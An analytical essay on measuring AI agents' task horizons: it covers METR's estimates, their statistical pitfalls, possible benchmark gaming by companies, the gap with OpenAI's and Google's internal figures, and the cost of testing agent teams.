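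An error in the time estimates for long tasks alone could look like acceleration. Suppose all the estimates above eight hours were twice the true times. As agents' horizons passed eight hours, they would appear to gain an extra doubling, equal to about four months of progress, and the chart would bend upwards. If the estimates were too short, real acceleration could go unnoticed.

The method of analysis also matters more for recent models. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. A 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress at the current pace. That is small compared with the confidence intervals but large enough to affect a comparison between two successive models.

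*How to game the METR plot* questions METR's choice of tasks. It argues that the original set had few tasks between two and four hours long, and that many of those were cybersecurity contests. Its author suspects that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task in this range partly because AI companies were then cautious about teaching such skills. A company could therefore have lengthened its models' measured horizons by training them on cybersecurity contests. On a chart, this would look like general progress. If several companies did it in the same year, the trend would appear to speed up.

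METR's November update added longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks lack the quick, automatic feedback that an agent gets from running a program.

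Models are also improving at these tasks. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while it rated those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain hard to establish for work that is difficult to check. Without a trend, nobody can tell whether growth on such work is exponential or superexponential.

This gap is a problem for the argument from decomposition, because an agent that manages a long project has to judge how to divide it and whether the pieces are good enough. If judgement improves more slowly than coding, agents could become excellent at the individual pieces well before they can be trusted to manage the project.

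### Horizons inside AI companies

AI companies can also see how their models do on employees' real work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. In November, an OpenAI follow-up looked at where agents still perform unevenly. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

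Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used these data and similar figures from Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are far off. METR had not measured every model, so Naam estimated horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the best models of September 2026, this gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. Comparing the same models still gives ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

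Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. If that continued, horizons on real work would grow exponentially at best, and the gap between tests and real work would keep widening.

The same company can have agents that do several days' work and agents that can't be relied on for a quarter of an hour. OpenAI's claim in September was about well-defined tasks, and OpenAI did not say that agents complete 80% of them. An 80% horizon over everything employees ask for is a much stricter measure.

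Naam answers three objections at the end of the article: the Epoch index may be a poor way to estimate horizons, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The last could matter a great deal. If 15% of requests can't succeed, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea behind an experiment is wrong, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to complete 80% of all requests. On METR's curve, if the 80% horizon is normally a fifth of the 50% horizon, this reduces it to a twenty-fifth. If a fifth of requests were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was.

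Differences in difficulty have a similar effect even when every task is possible. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* calculates an 80% horizon of about five minutes for a model that METR put at 42 minutes, because tasks of equal length varied so much in difficulty. The statistician working with METR got roughly twice METR's figures by treating measured and estimated human times separately. These estimates differ widely even though they use the same test results, so a large part of Naam's gap could come from how the 80% horizon is calculated.

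Four months of slow growth is also weak evidence about the trend. At METR's pace, horizons would double only about once in that time. Employees tend to give agents harder work as agents get better, and OpenAI says its researchers have been doing this. If October's two-hour tasks were harder than June's, the measured horizon would understate progress.

Still, it would take several such corrections to close a 33-fold gap. Hong's tests at Epoch AI, in which no model met the standard for employees, also suggest that much of the gap is real. The safest reading is that METR's trend describes self-contained tasks with clear goals, and that horizons on ordinary work are much shorter and grow at a rate nobody has yet measured well.

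### One agent at a time

METR could also be underestimating what agents achieve by dividing their work, because it tests them in a simple setup where one agent works through a task with a set of tools. In January 2026 it replaced its own testing software with Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and compared the two. On the original tasks, switching to Inspect raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered o3's from 94 to 78, both changes well within the confidence intervals. On the revised tasks, each of the three models tested with both frameworks had nearly the same horizon in each.

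This shows that horizons don't depend much on which of two simple setups METR uses. A team like the one that wrote the C compiler, with separate sessions, shared records and its own tests, might do much better on long projects. Most of METR's tasks are too short to reveal such an advantage, since teams help little on tasks of up to about 20 hours.

Cost is another obstacle. One attempt at the compiler cost nearly $20,000. If each of METR's 31 longest tasks cost that much per attempt, testing one model eight times on each would cost about $5 million.

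METR tested agents in a simple setup without elaborate software for managing teams, so such software can't explain why measured horizons have grown faster since 2024. If decomposition contributed, models must have learned to divide tasks on their own. If METR started testing well-organised teams of agents, measured horizons might jump, but it would take several more generations of models to tell whether horizons were also growing faster.
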